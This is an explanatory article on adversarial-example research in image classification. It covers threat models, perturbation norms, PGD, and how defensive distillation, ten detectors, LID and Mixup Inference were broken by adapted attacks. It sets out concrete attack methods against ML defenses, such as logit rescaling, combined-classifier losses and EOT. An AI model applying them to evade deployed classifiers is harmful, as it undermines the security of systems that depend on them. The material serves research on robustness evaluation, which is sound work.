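# Disputes over whether attacks on adversarial-example defenses respected the defenses' stated threat models

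## Threat models and what counts as breaking a defense

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. In the usual illustration, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the network returns a different label. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first work on this weakness to 2004, before modern neural networks, when researchers fooled simple spam filters with a few changes that left the message readable. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a group around Battista Biggio and another around Christian Szegedy found gradient-based attacks on neural networks at about the same time, and both published in 2013.

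Some defenses against adversarial examples change how the network trains, others clean the input before the network receives it, and others try to detect and reject doctored inputs. Researchers who propose a defense claim that it holds against attackers with certain limits. These limits (what the attackers want, what they know, how far they may change an input, and sometimes how much they may compute) make up the threat model. Other researchers then try to break the defense, which means showing that its accuracy under attack is lower than claimed. Sometimes the defenders object that the attack does not count because the attacker changed the image too much, used information the threat model assumed was secret, or computed for too long. Judging this objection requires knowing exactly what the defenders originally claimed.

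### Norms, budgets and projected gradient descent

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a second list, the perturbation, and a norm measures its size. L0 counts the entries that change, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, and L∞ is the largest single change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size allowed in the stated norm. For example, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attack several defenses with an L∞ budget of ε = 0.031, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 of its 256 levels.

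Budgets in different norms allow different changes to an image. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 0.031 alters the whole image faintly and has an L2 length of about 1.7 (0.031 × √3,072). Changing a single number from 0 to 1 produces one bright dot and has an L2 length of exactly 1. An L∞ budget of 0.031 therefore allows only the faint change, and an L2 budget of 1.5 allows only the dot.

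The most common way to search for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and on the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to make the loss grow. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set out the procedure, which for an L∞ budget comes to this:

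1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and return to step 2.

Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations of gradient descent. A failed projected gradient descent (PGD) attack does not by itself prove that a model is robust. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they conceded that isolated points with much higher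 loss might exist. The conjecture also assumes that the model's gradients help find adversarial examples. Under gradient masking they do not, and PGD fails even though adversarial examples exist. Attackers can then use methods such as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which substitutes a smooth approximation for a component with no usable gradient, and expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many draws of a randomized defense.

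### A claim about every permitted attacker

Dividing a threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability goes back at least to *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio et al., 2013). The goal can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Goodfellow points out that someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock has a targeted goal, because the system must misidentify the intruder as a person with access. A defense that resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones.

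Once these limits are fixed they pick out a set of attackers; call it A. For an attacker a and a test input i, let c(a, i) be 1 if the classifier still gives the right label after a has altered i, and 0 if it does not. Robust accuracy against the set is then

R(A) = average over test inputs i of [ minimum over attackers a in A of c(a, i) ].

To claim 80% robust accuracy is to claim that R(A) is at least 0.8. R(A) is the accuracy version of a formula that Mądry and colleagues write in terms of loss, which takes the worst permitted change to each input and then averages over inputs. If the defense draws random values at test time, c(a, i) becomes the probability of a correct label over those draws, because the attacker has to choose an image before the draws happen.

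The minimum is taken for each image before averaging, and this matters in practice. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on half the test images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy. An attacker who tries both on every image and keeps whichever works leaves 0%, so the claimed accuracy should be 0%.

R(A) is no higher than the accuracy that any single permitted attacker leaves, because on every input the minimum over the whole set is no higher than that attacker's result. One permitted attack that leaves 30% accuracy therefore refutes a claim of 80%, whatever the other attacks did. A defender can't prove the claim in the same way, since even a hundred failed attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues showed how loose that bound can be. They substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defenses they took from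 leading conferences, although nearly all of the defenses had been presented with tests against attacks tailored to them. Only a mathematical proof gives a lower bound, usually just for the particular inputs it covers.

(There is a statistical footnote. On a random sample of 100 images a true 80% will wander by about 4 points either way, so an attack that leaves 77 of them standing has not shown much. The disputes that matter usually involve far larger gaps.)

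It also follows that if a larger set B contains every attacker in A, R(B) cannot exceed R(A), because the minimum over B is taken over all the attackers in A as well. Allowing attackers a bigger budget, more knowledge or more computation can therefore only lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged.

Suppose a team claims 80% robust accuracy at L∞ ε = 0.031. An attack that leaves 30% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and stays within the team's other limits refutes the claim. An attack that does the same at ε = 0.02 also refutes it, because every change within 0.02 is also within 0.031. An attack that leaves 30% at ε = 0.06, about 15 levels out of 256, shows that robust accuracy over that larger set is at most 30%, which is compatible with 80% over the smaller one.

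The result at 0.06 may still be worth knowing, because if people cannot see a change of that size either, the defense protects its users less than the headline figure suggests. But the budget has to be limited somewhere, since an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image uniformly gray, and no classifier can then beat guessing. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), a group that included both builders and breakers of defenses, hold attack papers to the same rule. If a defense paper claims robustness up to an L2 norm of 1.5, adversarial examples that respect only some L∞ limit are useful research but do not break the defense.

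Anyone can check whether an adversarial image respects the perturbation limit by subtracting the original and measuring the difference, regardless of how the attacker found it. Limits on the attacker's knowledge and computation apply to the search, so they cannot be checked from the image alone. If a defense is claimed to work only against attackers who lack the model's weights, an adversarial image found using the weights proves that such an image exists, but not that an attacker without the weights would find one, so it does not refute the claim.

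When a threat model gives the attacker full knowledge and states no limit on computation, the distinction disappears, and robust accuracy is the share of test inputs with no misclassified point inside the perturbation budget. A defender may cap the attacker's computation, which Mądry and colleagues compare to cryptography, where security claims cover only attackers whose computing time stays within a polynomial bound. But Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

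### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defense. For randomized defenses, Athalye and colleagues make the usual exception that the attacker knows the distribution of the random values but not the values drawn at test time. A black-box attacker doesn't know the weights, but can query the model and study its answers, or mount a transfer attack by making adversarial examples on a different model in the hope that they also fool the target. The term "black-box" can describe different levels of access. Under the heading "Fifty Shades of Gray Box Attacks", Goodfellow asks whether the attacker may send queries at all, and whether the answers include probabilities or only the label.

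If the other limits are equal, a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. The white-box attacker has the model, so they can query it, train the substitute model that a transfer attack needs, and ignore the gradients. A black-box attack that stays within the budget therefore refutes a white-box claim, but an attack that needs the weights does not refute a purely black-box claim. For the same reason, when query attacks do better than gradient attacks on the same model, Athalye and colleagues take it as a sign that the gradients are misleading and the gradient attack was poor.

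An attacker's knowledge of the defense is separate from their knowledge of the weights. An oblivious attacker does not know that a defense exists. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) calls this attacker "zero-knowledge" and describes them as making adversarial examples for the unprotected network, unaware of the detector. An adaptive attacker designs an attack after the defense is fully specified, in order to defeat it within its threat model. Goodfellow distinguishes the two cases by who moves first. A defender who moves second can train on the attacks and usually wins, but the problem is extremely hard for a defender who moves first. Robustness to oblivious attackers is a weaker claim than robustness to adaptive attacks, because an attacker who knows about a defense can always attack as though it were absent.

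People often confuse "adaptive" with "white-box". An attack is adaptive if it is designed for the particular defense, whatever access the attacker has to the model. An evaluator with white-box access has every weight but can still run only PGD with its default settings, which is not adaptive. An attacker can also adapt without the weights. Carlini and Wagner's "limited-knowledge" attacker knows which defense is in place and how it was trained, trains a substitute the same way on other data, attacks the substitute, and uses the resulting adversarial examples against the real system.

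"Gray-box" is worse because its definitions conflict. Biggio and Roli's gray-box attacker typically knows the input features and the type of learning algorithm but not the training data or the weights. A recent survey, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), uses the term in much the same way. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) use it to mean nearly the reverse: an attacker who has the architecture and weights but is unaware of the defense. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the term as they do, while *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) treats gray-box as another name for transfer attacks. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines it as a range of attackers between black-box and white-box. An attacker who knows the weights but not the defense is neither stronger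 nor weaker than one who knows the defense but not the weights, because neither has all of the other's knowledge. Robust accuracy measured against one therefore gives no bound on robust accuracy against the other.

Papers also use other labels inconsistently, so two threat models with the same labels can allow different attackers. Biggio and Roli use "zero-knowledge" for black-box attackers with query access, while *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) uses "black-box" for attackers who are unaware of the defense.

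### Three questions in one dispute

When researchers reject an attack on their defense as out of bounds, three questions tend to get mixed up: whether the attack fell within the defense's threat model, whether that threat model was stated clearly, and whether the attacks it allows were worth defending against.

A successful attack refutes a defense's robustness claim if and only if it stays within the threat model stated in that claim. An attack that exceeds ε = 0.031 does not refute a claim of robustness up to that bound, even though real attackers may not respect the bound. If a paper claims white-box robustness, a defender cannot validly object that an attack used the model's weights.

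In slides for a talk on their paper, Athalye and colleagues give an example of a good claim: 90% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when L2 distortion is below 5 and the attacker has white-box knowledge. An attack would refute this claim by reducing accuracy below 90% within those limits. Carlini and colleagues observe that a defense without a threat model is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. It is impossible if the defenders can add a limit after seeing each attack, and trivial if there are no limits, because an attacker can then replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. An attack on a vaguely worded claim may refute one reasonable reading of it but not another, and the wording is then partly at fault.

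A defense's accuracy under a set of allowed attacks doesn't show whether that set was worth defending against. A defense can withstand every attack in the set because the set includes only attacks that nobody is worried about. Goodfellow calls norm-bounded perturbations a "toy game" that is useful for basic research, because the rules are clear and winning is hard, but irrelevant to most practical security. Carlini and colleagues agree that real attackers do not respect such limits, but they think a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

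Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which computer security took from cryptography, designers assume that the attacker knows how the system works. They may still keep small secrets such as encryption keys. Carlini and colleagues ask that any secret in a defense be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random values drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows roughly what the output should have been can recover the vector by subtraction.

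## Defensive distillation and ten detectors: tests against attackers unaware of the defense

Many early researchers tested their defenses only with existing attacks written for unprotected networks. Such a test shows whether a defense stops an attacker who doesn't try to get around it. Defensive distillation, a popular defense from 2015, passed such tests almost perfectly but failed once someone adjusted the attack.

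### How defensive distillation works

The last layer of a typical classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_N into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature pushes the probabilities closer together. Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one by training the small one on the large one's probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defense:

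1. Train a network on the usual labels at a high temperature, for example 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might come out as 60% a 7 and 40% a 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the second network.

The softer labels were meant to keep the second network from becoming overconfident, so that small changes to an image would affect its output less.

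To test this, they used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which some of them had designed. JSMA uses gradients to pick a few pixels and changes each a lot. They aimed at all nine wrong labels for each of 100 images and let the attack change at most 112 input values. This is a seventh of an image in MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 grey images of handwritten digits. Distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

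The threat model assumed a fairly strong attacker, who could have direct access to the network's architecture and parameters. Papernot and colleagues admitted that other attacks might still work and named a few for future study. But they doubted that knowing about the defense would help an attacker. They argued that existing attacks were already close to optimal whatever the target, so it was unclear how an attacker could adapt.

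### A small repair to the attack

Part of the case for distillation was a calculation that a network's probabilities become less sensitive to its input as T rises, if the logits stay fixed. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out that the logits don't stay fixed, because a network trained at T = 100 can cancel the effect of dividing by T by making its logits about 100 times larger. They found that the absolute values of the logits added up to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. Resetting the temperature to 1 leaves these larger logits in place.

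A network with two labels might have logits of 5 and 0 before distillation and 500 and 0 after it. At T = 1, the second label then has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the probabilities also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in, even if an adversarial example is close by.

JSMA can also use the logits, as originally published, but then it fails for another reason. It gives the same weight to a change in any logit, even for labels with no chance of being predicted. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the output, yet the attack may reject a useful pixel because of it. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant changes along with the relevant ones.

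Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and taking the gradient of the resulting probabilities. Dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which is largest, so the network gives the same answers and only the attacker's gradient calculation changes. In the example, the logits go back to 5 and 0, the second label gets a probability of 0.7%, and the gradient is usable again. Carlini and Wagner also picked pixels one at a time instead of in pairs, and ranked them by a slightly different formula.

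With these changes the attack produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images, against the 0.45% originally reported. It changed 36.4 pixels on average, under 5% of the image. The attack stayed with the original goal, the original way of measuring changes and the white-box access that the defenders had allowed. (Carlini and Wagner mention no change to the 112-pixel cap. Even without a cap, an average of 36.4 means that fewer than a third of the successful images could have exceeded it.)

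The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undistilled network, with 45 pixels changed on average. The distilled network therefore looks easier to attack, but Carlini and Wagner concede that the comparison is unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

The 0.45% figure is still valid as a measurement of unmodified JSMA, but the broader claim of robustness does not hold. Papernot and colleagues had defined robustness as the smallest change that alters a network's label, averaged over images, and estimated that distillation raised it on MNIST from 1.55% of the pixels to about 14%. The smallest change is a minimum over every possible attack, but they had estimated it with only one. Their estimate was far too high, because an attack can succeed on nearly every image by changing under 5% of the pixels.

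### What the defenders conceded

Papernot and McDaniel published further results in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, dated 19 July 2016. The report doesn't mention Carlini and Wagner's note on breaking the defense. It adds a test with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by ε in a single step. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, distillation at T = 100 cut that attack's success rate from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

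Carlini and Wagner didn't dispute this result. In a longer paper the same year, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they reported that the fast gradient sign method still fails on distilled networks after the attacker divides the logits by T, and said they could not explain why. But they built three new attacks, for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms, that work on the logits directly, so the attacker doesn't need to know T. With each attack, they found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

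On MNIST, the L∞ attack needed an average change of 0.18 for a randomly chosen target label and 0.25 for the hardest one. Both are below the 0.3 limit used for the fast gradient sign method, so the method failed even though adversarial examples were plentiful within that limit.

Distillation made the attacker's job slightly harder. The average L2 change needed rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner say distillation adds almost no value, which is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the change nearly doubled. Still, 0.60 is less than the L2 change from switching one colour value in one pixel from 0 to 1.

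In May 2017, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers "can now" evade the defense in two ways. One is an optimization attack such as Carlini and Wagner's, which they said works because distillation masks gradients instead of reducing the model's errors. The other is a transfer attack from an undefended network trained to mimic the distilled one. An attacker can use the transfer attack without knowing that the target uses distillation, so the defense was not safe even from oblivious attackers. Papernot and McDaniel did not object that either attack violated their threat model. They maintained only that distillation had worked against the attacks known when they proposed it.

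They also offered a revised version, which keeps the temperature at 1 and teaches the network an extra label for suspicious inputs. This time they tested with Carlini and Wagner's optimization attack and with transfer attacks, and reported that the optimization attack still succeeded under some settings. They used only MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary. A survey from January 2018, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, still described the new attacks as "claimed to be successful" against distillation, months after distillation's inventors had agreed that the attacks worked.

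### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

By 2017 many researchers had stopped trying to label adversarial images correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. The limited-knowledge attacker has to work from a substitute model. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's parameters and tries to fool it and the classifier together. Where the classifier and the detector were separate models, the limited-knowledge attacker had full access to the classifier, so that any extra difficulty had to come from the detector.

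Carlini and Wagner began from their own L2 attack. For an original image x and a target label t, it looks for an image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

and Z(x′)_i is the classifier's logit for label i. The squared distance keeps the change small. The loss ℓ falls as the target's logit overtakes the others, and stops falling once the target leads by κ. A larger κ therefore produces an image that the classifier mislabels with more confidence. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

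This formula takes no account of a detector, so they added one. Suppose the detector gives each image a score D(x), positive if it judges the image adversarial and negative if it judges it clean. For a classifier with N labels, Carlini and Wagner define a combined classifier G with N + 1. The first N logits are the original ones, and the new "adversarial" label gets

G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1) · max over i of Z(x)_i

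Suppose the largest ordinary logit is 8. If D(x) is 0.5, the new label's logit is 12, so G returns the new label. If D(x) is −0.5, the new label's logit is 4, so G returns the ordinary label. As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, G returns an ordinary label only for images that the detector accepts. An attacker who runs the usual attack on G with target t is therefore looking for an image that is misclassified as t and accepted by the detector.

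The formula must be chosen carefully, because if the loss varies over several orders of magnitude, no single value of c balances it against the distance, and the search fails even when adversarial examples exist. Carlini and Wagner had this problem with a detector designed by Reuben Feinman and colleagues. The detector runs the classifier many times on the same image with dropout, which switches off random neurons, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. The combined-classifier attack did badly against it because the detector measures variation in probabilities rather than logits.

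They then drew several fixed versions of the random network and minimized the average of ℓ across them, much as in expectation over transformation. An image that gets the same wrong label from all the versions also passes the detector's consistency check. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Their first attempt was also adaptive, and if they had stopped when it failed, they would have reached the wrong conclusion about the detector.

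### What happened to the detectors

Two more detectors make useful comparisons. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra label for adversarial examples. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues attached a second network to the classifier's inner layers. Carlini and Wagner measured the following detection rates and L2 changes:

| Detector | Images | Simple attacks detected | Strong attack detected, attacker unaware | Mean L2 change without detector | Mean L2 change to fool both |
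|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse: extra label | MNIST | nearly 100% | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Metzen: inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Feinman: dropout | MNIST | 96% | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The simple attacks are the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, and the strong attack is Carlini and Wagner's. They used its high-confidence form for the dropout detector.

Grosse's detector caught 98.5% of strong adversarial examples made without knowledge of it, but an attack that took the detector into account succeeded every time, with only 10% more distortion. Carlini and Wagner also tested an attack without access to the weights. They split the training data in two, trained a detector on each half, attacked one and tried the resulting images on the other. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean L2 change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither network had a detector.

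Metzen's detector performed poorly even against the unaware attacker. It caught 81% of the strong adversarial examples but also flagged 28% of clean images, which would make it useless in practice. Carlini and Wagner's copy of the detector may partly explain this, since they found it very hard to train and reported the best version they managed. But that version matched the original 99% on simple attacks, so it was a fair copy by the original standard.

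Other detectors failed even against attacks that made no attempt to evade them. Xin Li and Fuxin Li built a chain of simple classifiers to detect statistical oddities in the network's inner layers. On MNIST, the chain rejected over 92% of clean images and caught only 8% of adversarial ones. Grosse and colleagues also proposed a statistical test that compared a batch of suspect images with a batch of clean ones. It missed the strong attack on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images in the batch.

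Some detectors worked only on MNIST. Another of Feinman's detectors flags an image if the network's inner representation of it is unlike those of training images with the same label. It detected attacks made without knowledge of the defense on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it rated the adversarial version as more typical than the original 80% of the time. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had found that adversarial digits stand out in certain statistical components of the image. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the image borders, which are almost always black in clean MNIST images and which attacks tend to change. They found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10.

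A few detectors did force the attacker to make larger changes to images. Fooling Feinman's representation detector on MNIST raised the mean L2 change from 2.05 to 3.81, enough that people could begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector required changes nearly five times as large, though they were still invisible. In the final paper, Carlini and Wagner call the dropout detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

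How much these attacks refute depends on what the detectors' designers had claimed. If they claimed only that a detector catches attackers who don't know about it, an attack that uses the detector's parameters doesn't refute the claim, and only failures against unaware attackers count. But several of the detectors relied on the claim that adversarial images differ measurably from natural ones. Feinman and colleagues, for example, argued that the two come from different distributions. A misclassified image that looks ordinary by the proposed measure is a counterexample to such a claim regardless of what the attacker knew, and Carlini and Wagner could readily produce such images.

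Carlini and Wagner thank Grosse, Feinman, Fuxin Li and Metzen in their acknowledgements for discussing their defenses, and mention no objection from any of them. The designers of seven of the ten detectors had not released code, even after Carlini and Wagner contacted them, so most of the attacks were run on reconstructions. A designer could reasonably have asked whether a reconstruction was faithful, but that is a different question from whether an attack stayed within the defense's threat model.

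### The case for testing with an unaware attacker

Testing a detector against an attacker unaware of it takes little effort, and a detector that misses this attacker will also miss one who knows about it. Carlini and Wagner used the test as a first check, before they built anything specific to a detector.

Some attackers also really are unaware of the defense. A company might add a detector to its image filter without announcing it, and most of the people trying to get past the filter might be using downloaded attack software. Stopping them would be useful even if an expert could still get past. A paper could accurately claim only that its defense stops such attackers, and other researchers could test that claim.

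One problem with relying on this is that unaware attackers vary in strength. A claim to stop them covers strong attacks as well as weak ones, and the dropout detector's detection rate fell from 96% to 75% when the unaware attacker switched to a better attack. Many of the original tests were too weak to support even this modest claim.

The other is that attackers may not stay unaware of the defense. Once a method is public, an attacker can guess that a company is using it, and the transfer attack on Grosse's detector needed little more than that guess and some similar training data. It is also hard to reconcile Kerckhoffs' principle with a defense that works only while nobody suspects it, because the method itself is the secret and the company can't replace it as easily as a leaked key.

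I would therefore accept an unaware attacker's success as evidence against a defense, and treat that attacker's failure as very weak evidence for it.

Failing a test against zero-knowledge attackers, who are unaware of the defense, counts more against a defense than passing counts in its favor. Some readers of the 2017 paper nevertheless cited it to justify testing only against such attackers, although Carlini and Wagner had used that test only to reject defenses. Researchers later disagreed about how much a defender can claim from such a test in the cases of two other defenses, local intrinsic dimensionality and Mixup Inference.

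In the 2019 evaluation guidelines, Carlini and his colleagues reject that use of the 2017 paper. They see no justification for studying a zero-knowledge threat model, and they call defending against a zero-knowledge attacker "an absolute bare-minimum" that gives no sign of how a defense will fare against further attacks. They add that Carlini and Wagner regret not having made this explicit in the 2017 paper, and they discourage anyone from citing it in support of the zero-knowledge model. Nicolas Papernot, who had proposed defensive distillation four years earlier, co-wrote the guidelines.

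## Local intrinsic dimensionality and Mixup Inference: disputes over whether robustness was claimed

The designers of a later detector, based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), told the researchers who attacked it that they had not intended it as a defense. If they had claimed no robustness, the attack had no claim to refute, so settling the dispute depends on what they wrote in their paper.

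### Estimating dimension from distances

Scatter points evenly over a flat sheet and draw a circle around one of them. Doubling the circle's radius quadruples the number of points inside, and ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, the dimension of the sheet. In a solid block the number grows eightfold, and ln 8 / ln 2 = 3. LID applies this idea around a single point x. If F(r) is the probability that a randomly chosen data point lies within distance r of x, then

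LID(x) = limit as r → 0 of r · F′(r) / F(r)

Nobody knows F for real images. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, therefore used an estimate based on the distances r₁, …, r_k from x to its k nearest neighbors, with r_k the largest:

estimate = −1 / [ (1/k) Σ ln(r_i / r_k) ]

Four neighbors at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of about 1.7, while neighbors at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5. The estimate is high when the nearest neighbors all lie at nearly the same distance.

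Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to score high on local intrinsic dimensionality. In their view, natural images lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. An attacker can change every pixel, which tends to push the image off its surface, so its neighbors come from several surfaces.

Ma and colleagues' detector estimates local intrinsic dimensionality at every layer of the network by comparing the image with 100 clean ones. A simple classifier, trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images, uses these estimates to decide whether the image is adversarial. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random harmless one (guessing would give 50%). On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 98.94% against Carlini and Wagner's optimization attack, compared with 93.77% for a detector that combined Feinman's two signals.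 A version trained against only the fast gradient sign method still reached 93.32% against the optimization attack. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that adversarial images from different attacks have similar dimensional properties.

### An attack that ignored the detector

They also attacked the detector themselves, with full knowledge of it, by adding a penalty for high LID to Carlini and Wagner's objective. Run on 1,000 images, the attack failed every time against the full detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers). Against a simplified detector that used only one layer, it failed on 100%, 95.7% and 97.2% of images respectively. They concluded that including LID in the attacker's objective did not make detection harder.

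The 100% failure rate should have been a warning that the attack was stuck. The attack penalizes large changes but sets no limit on their size, so an ordinary photograph of some other object would almost always be a valid solution, because the classifier would give it a different label and the detector would accept it. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack got stuck because its gradient accounts only for distances to the current nearest neighbors. As the image changes, other images become its nearest neighbors, so the gradient points the wrong way.

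They dropped the penalty instead of repairing it, and made high-confidence adversarial examples for the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of LID might. They tested one detector supplied by Ma and colleagues and another they trained themselves. With an L∞ budget of 0.015, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the adversarial examples as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified test images.

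(A summary table in the same paper gives 5% accuracy at the larger budget of 0.031. A larger budget cannot raise robust accuracy, so the two figures probably don't count the same thing. Either is close to zero.)

Ma and colleagues had little basis for objecting that these changes were too large, because they had set no perturbation budget and their tests included larger ones. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ change of 0.015 has an L2 length of at most 0.83, while three of the five attacks they tested made average L2 changes between 2.7 and 3.7.

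Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) also tested LID against oblivious attackers and transfer attacks in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. In the oblivious setting, they varied the confidence of the adversarial examples. They found LID ineffective on examples made for a different network and concluded that it had limited ability to characterize adversarial examples.

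### Which sentences claim robustness

Athalye and colleagues report that Ma and colleagues stressed, in personal communication, that the LID classifier was not intended as a defense. Athalye and colleagues accepted this and framed their test as a study of what would happen if someone used LID as one. That framing is hard to reconcile with their counting LID among the defenses they had broken, in a paper whose abstract describes those defenses as "white-box-secure".

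A sentence in a paper claims something about robustness if an attack that the authors never ran could show it to be false. This test is more useful than asking what the authors intended.

The AUC of 98.94% measures detection of one attack with particular settings, and no later attack can change it. But Ma and colleagues also wrote that adversarial examples have significantly higher estimated LID than normal ones, without limiting this to the attacks they had tried. The high-confidence examples are evidence against this, since a detector built on LID could hardly tell them from clean images. Their list of contributions also states that the detector "is robust to the Optimization-based attack" of Carlini and Wagner. This explicitly claims robustness, and a higher confidence setting was enough to refute it. They introduced their adaptive attack to "further evaluate the robustness" of the detector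 and ran it in a white-box setting. Any white-box attacker can also use an oblivious attack, so the success of an oblivious attack counts against the claim of white-box robustness too.

The reply "we did not propose a defense" is a reason not to rely on the detector in practice, and it would be unfair to accuse Ma and colleagues of promising a finished product. But the reply doesn't withdraw a sentence about robustness. Even a disclaimer printed in the paper wouldn't do that, and other readers never see a private message. Ma and colleagues could have avoided claiming robustness by limiting their conclusions to the five attacks at the settings they tested and calling the failed adaptive attack inconclusive.

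### Mixup Inference and the order of averaging

Mixup Inference, which Tianyu Pang and colleagues published in 2020, raises a similar question about a defense that its designers did call a defense. It blends the input with other images before classifying it. For an input x, clean images s₁, …, s_K drawn at random and a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, the output is

F(x) = (1/K) Σ f( λx + (1 − λ)s_k )

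where f is the network's vector of predictions. If an attacker has added a perturbation δ to x, each mixture contains only λδ. With λ = 0.5, a change of 8 brightness levels shrinks to 4 and lands on top of a faded picture of something else. A perturbation designed for the original image may no longer work.

That reasonably explains why an oblivious attacker might fail, and the main results assumed such an attacker. Mixing is much less of an obstacle to an attacker who knows about it, because blending consists of multiplication and addition, and gradients pass through both. The attacker doesn't know which images the defense will draw, but can draw others from the same collection and optimize the attack to work on average.

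Tramèr and colleagues found the paper's adaptive test unclear and weak. It is weak because the attacker runs a complete attack on each mixture separately and then averages the resulting perturbations. In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker instead keeps a single perturbation and, at each step, updates it using the average of its gradients on all the mixtures.

A toy example shows the difference. Suppose an attacker can change two pixels by amounts a and b, each between −1 and 1 in units of the budget, and there are two mixtures with losses

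L₁ = 3a − b and L₂ = −a + 3b

An attack on the first mixture alone ends at a = 1, b = −1, and an attack on the second alone ends at a = −1, b = 1. Each change raises the loss on one mixture and lowers it on the other. Averaging the two changes cancels them out, which returns the original image (a = 0, b = 0), so neither loss rises. Averaging the gradients instead, (3, −1) and (−1, 3), gives (1, 1). Following that average leads to a = 1, b = 1, where both losses equal 2.

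Averaging the results of separate attacks has another problem on real networks, whose gradients vary with the input. Each attack computes gradients along its own path, and the averaged image may not lie on any of those paths. EOT computes every gradient at the image it is changing. Averaging these gradients gives the gradient of the average objective, which is the quantity the attack should increase.

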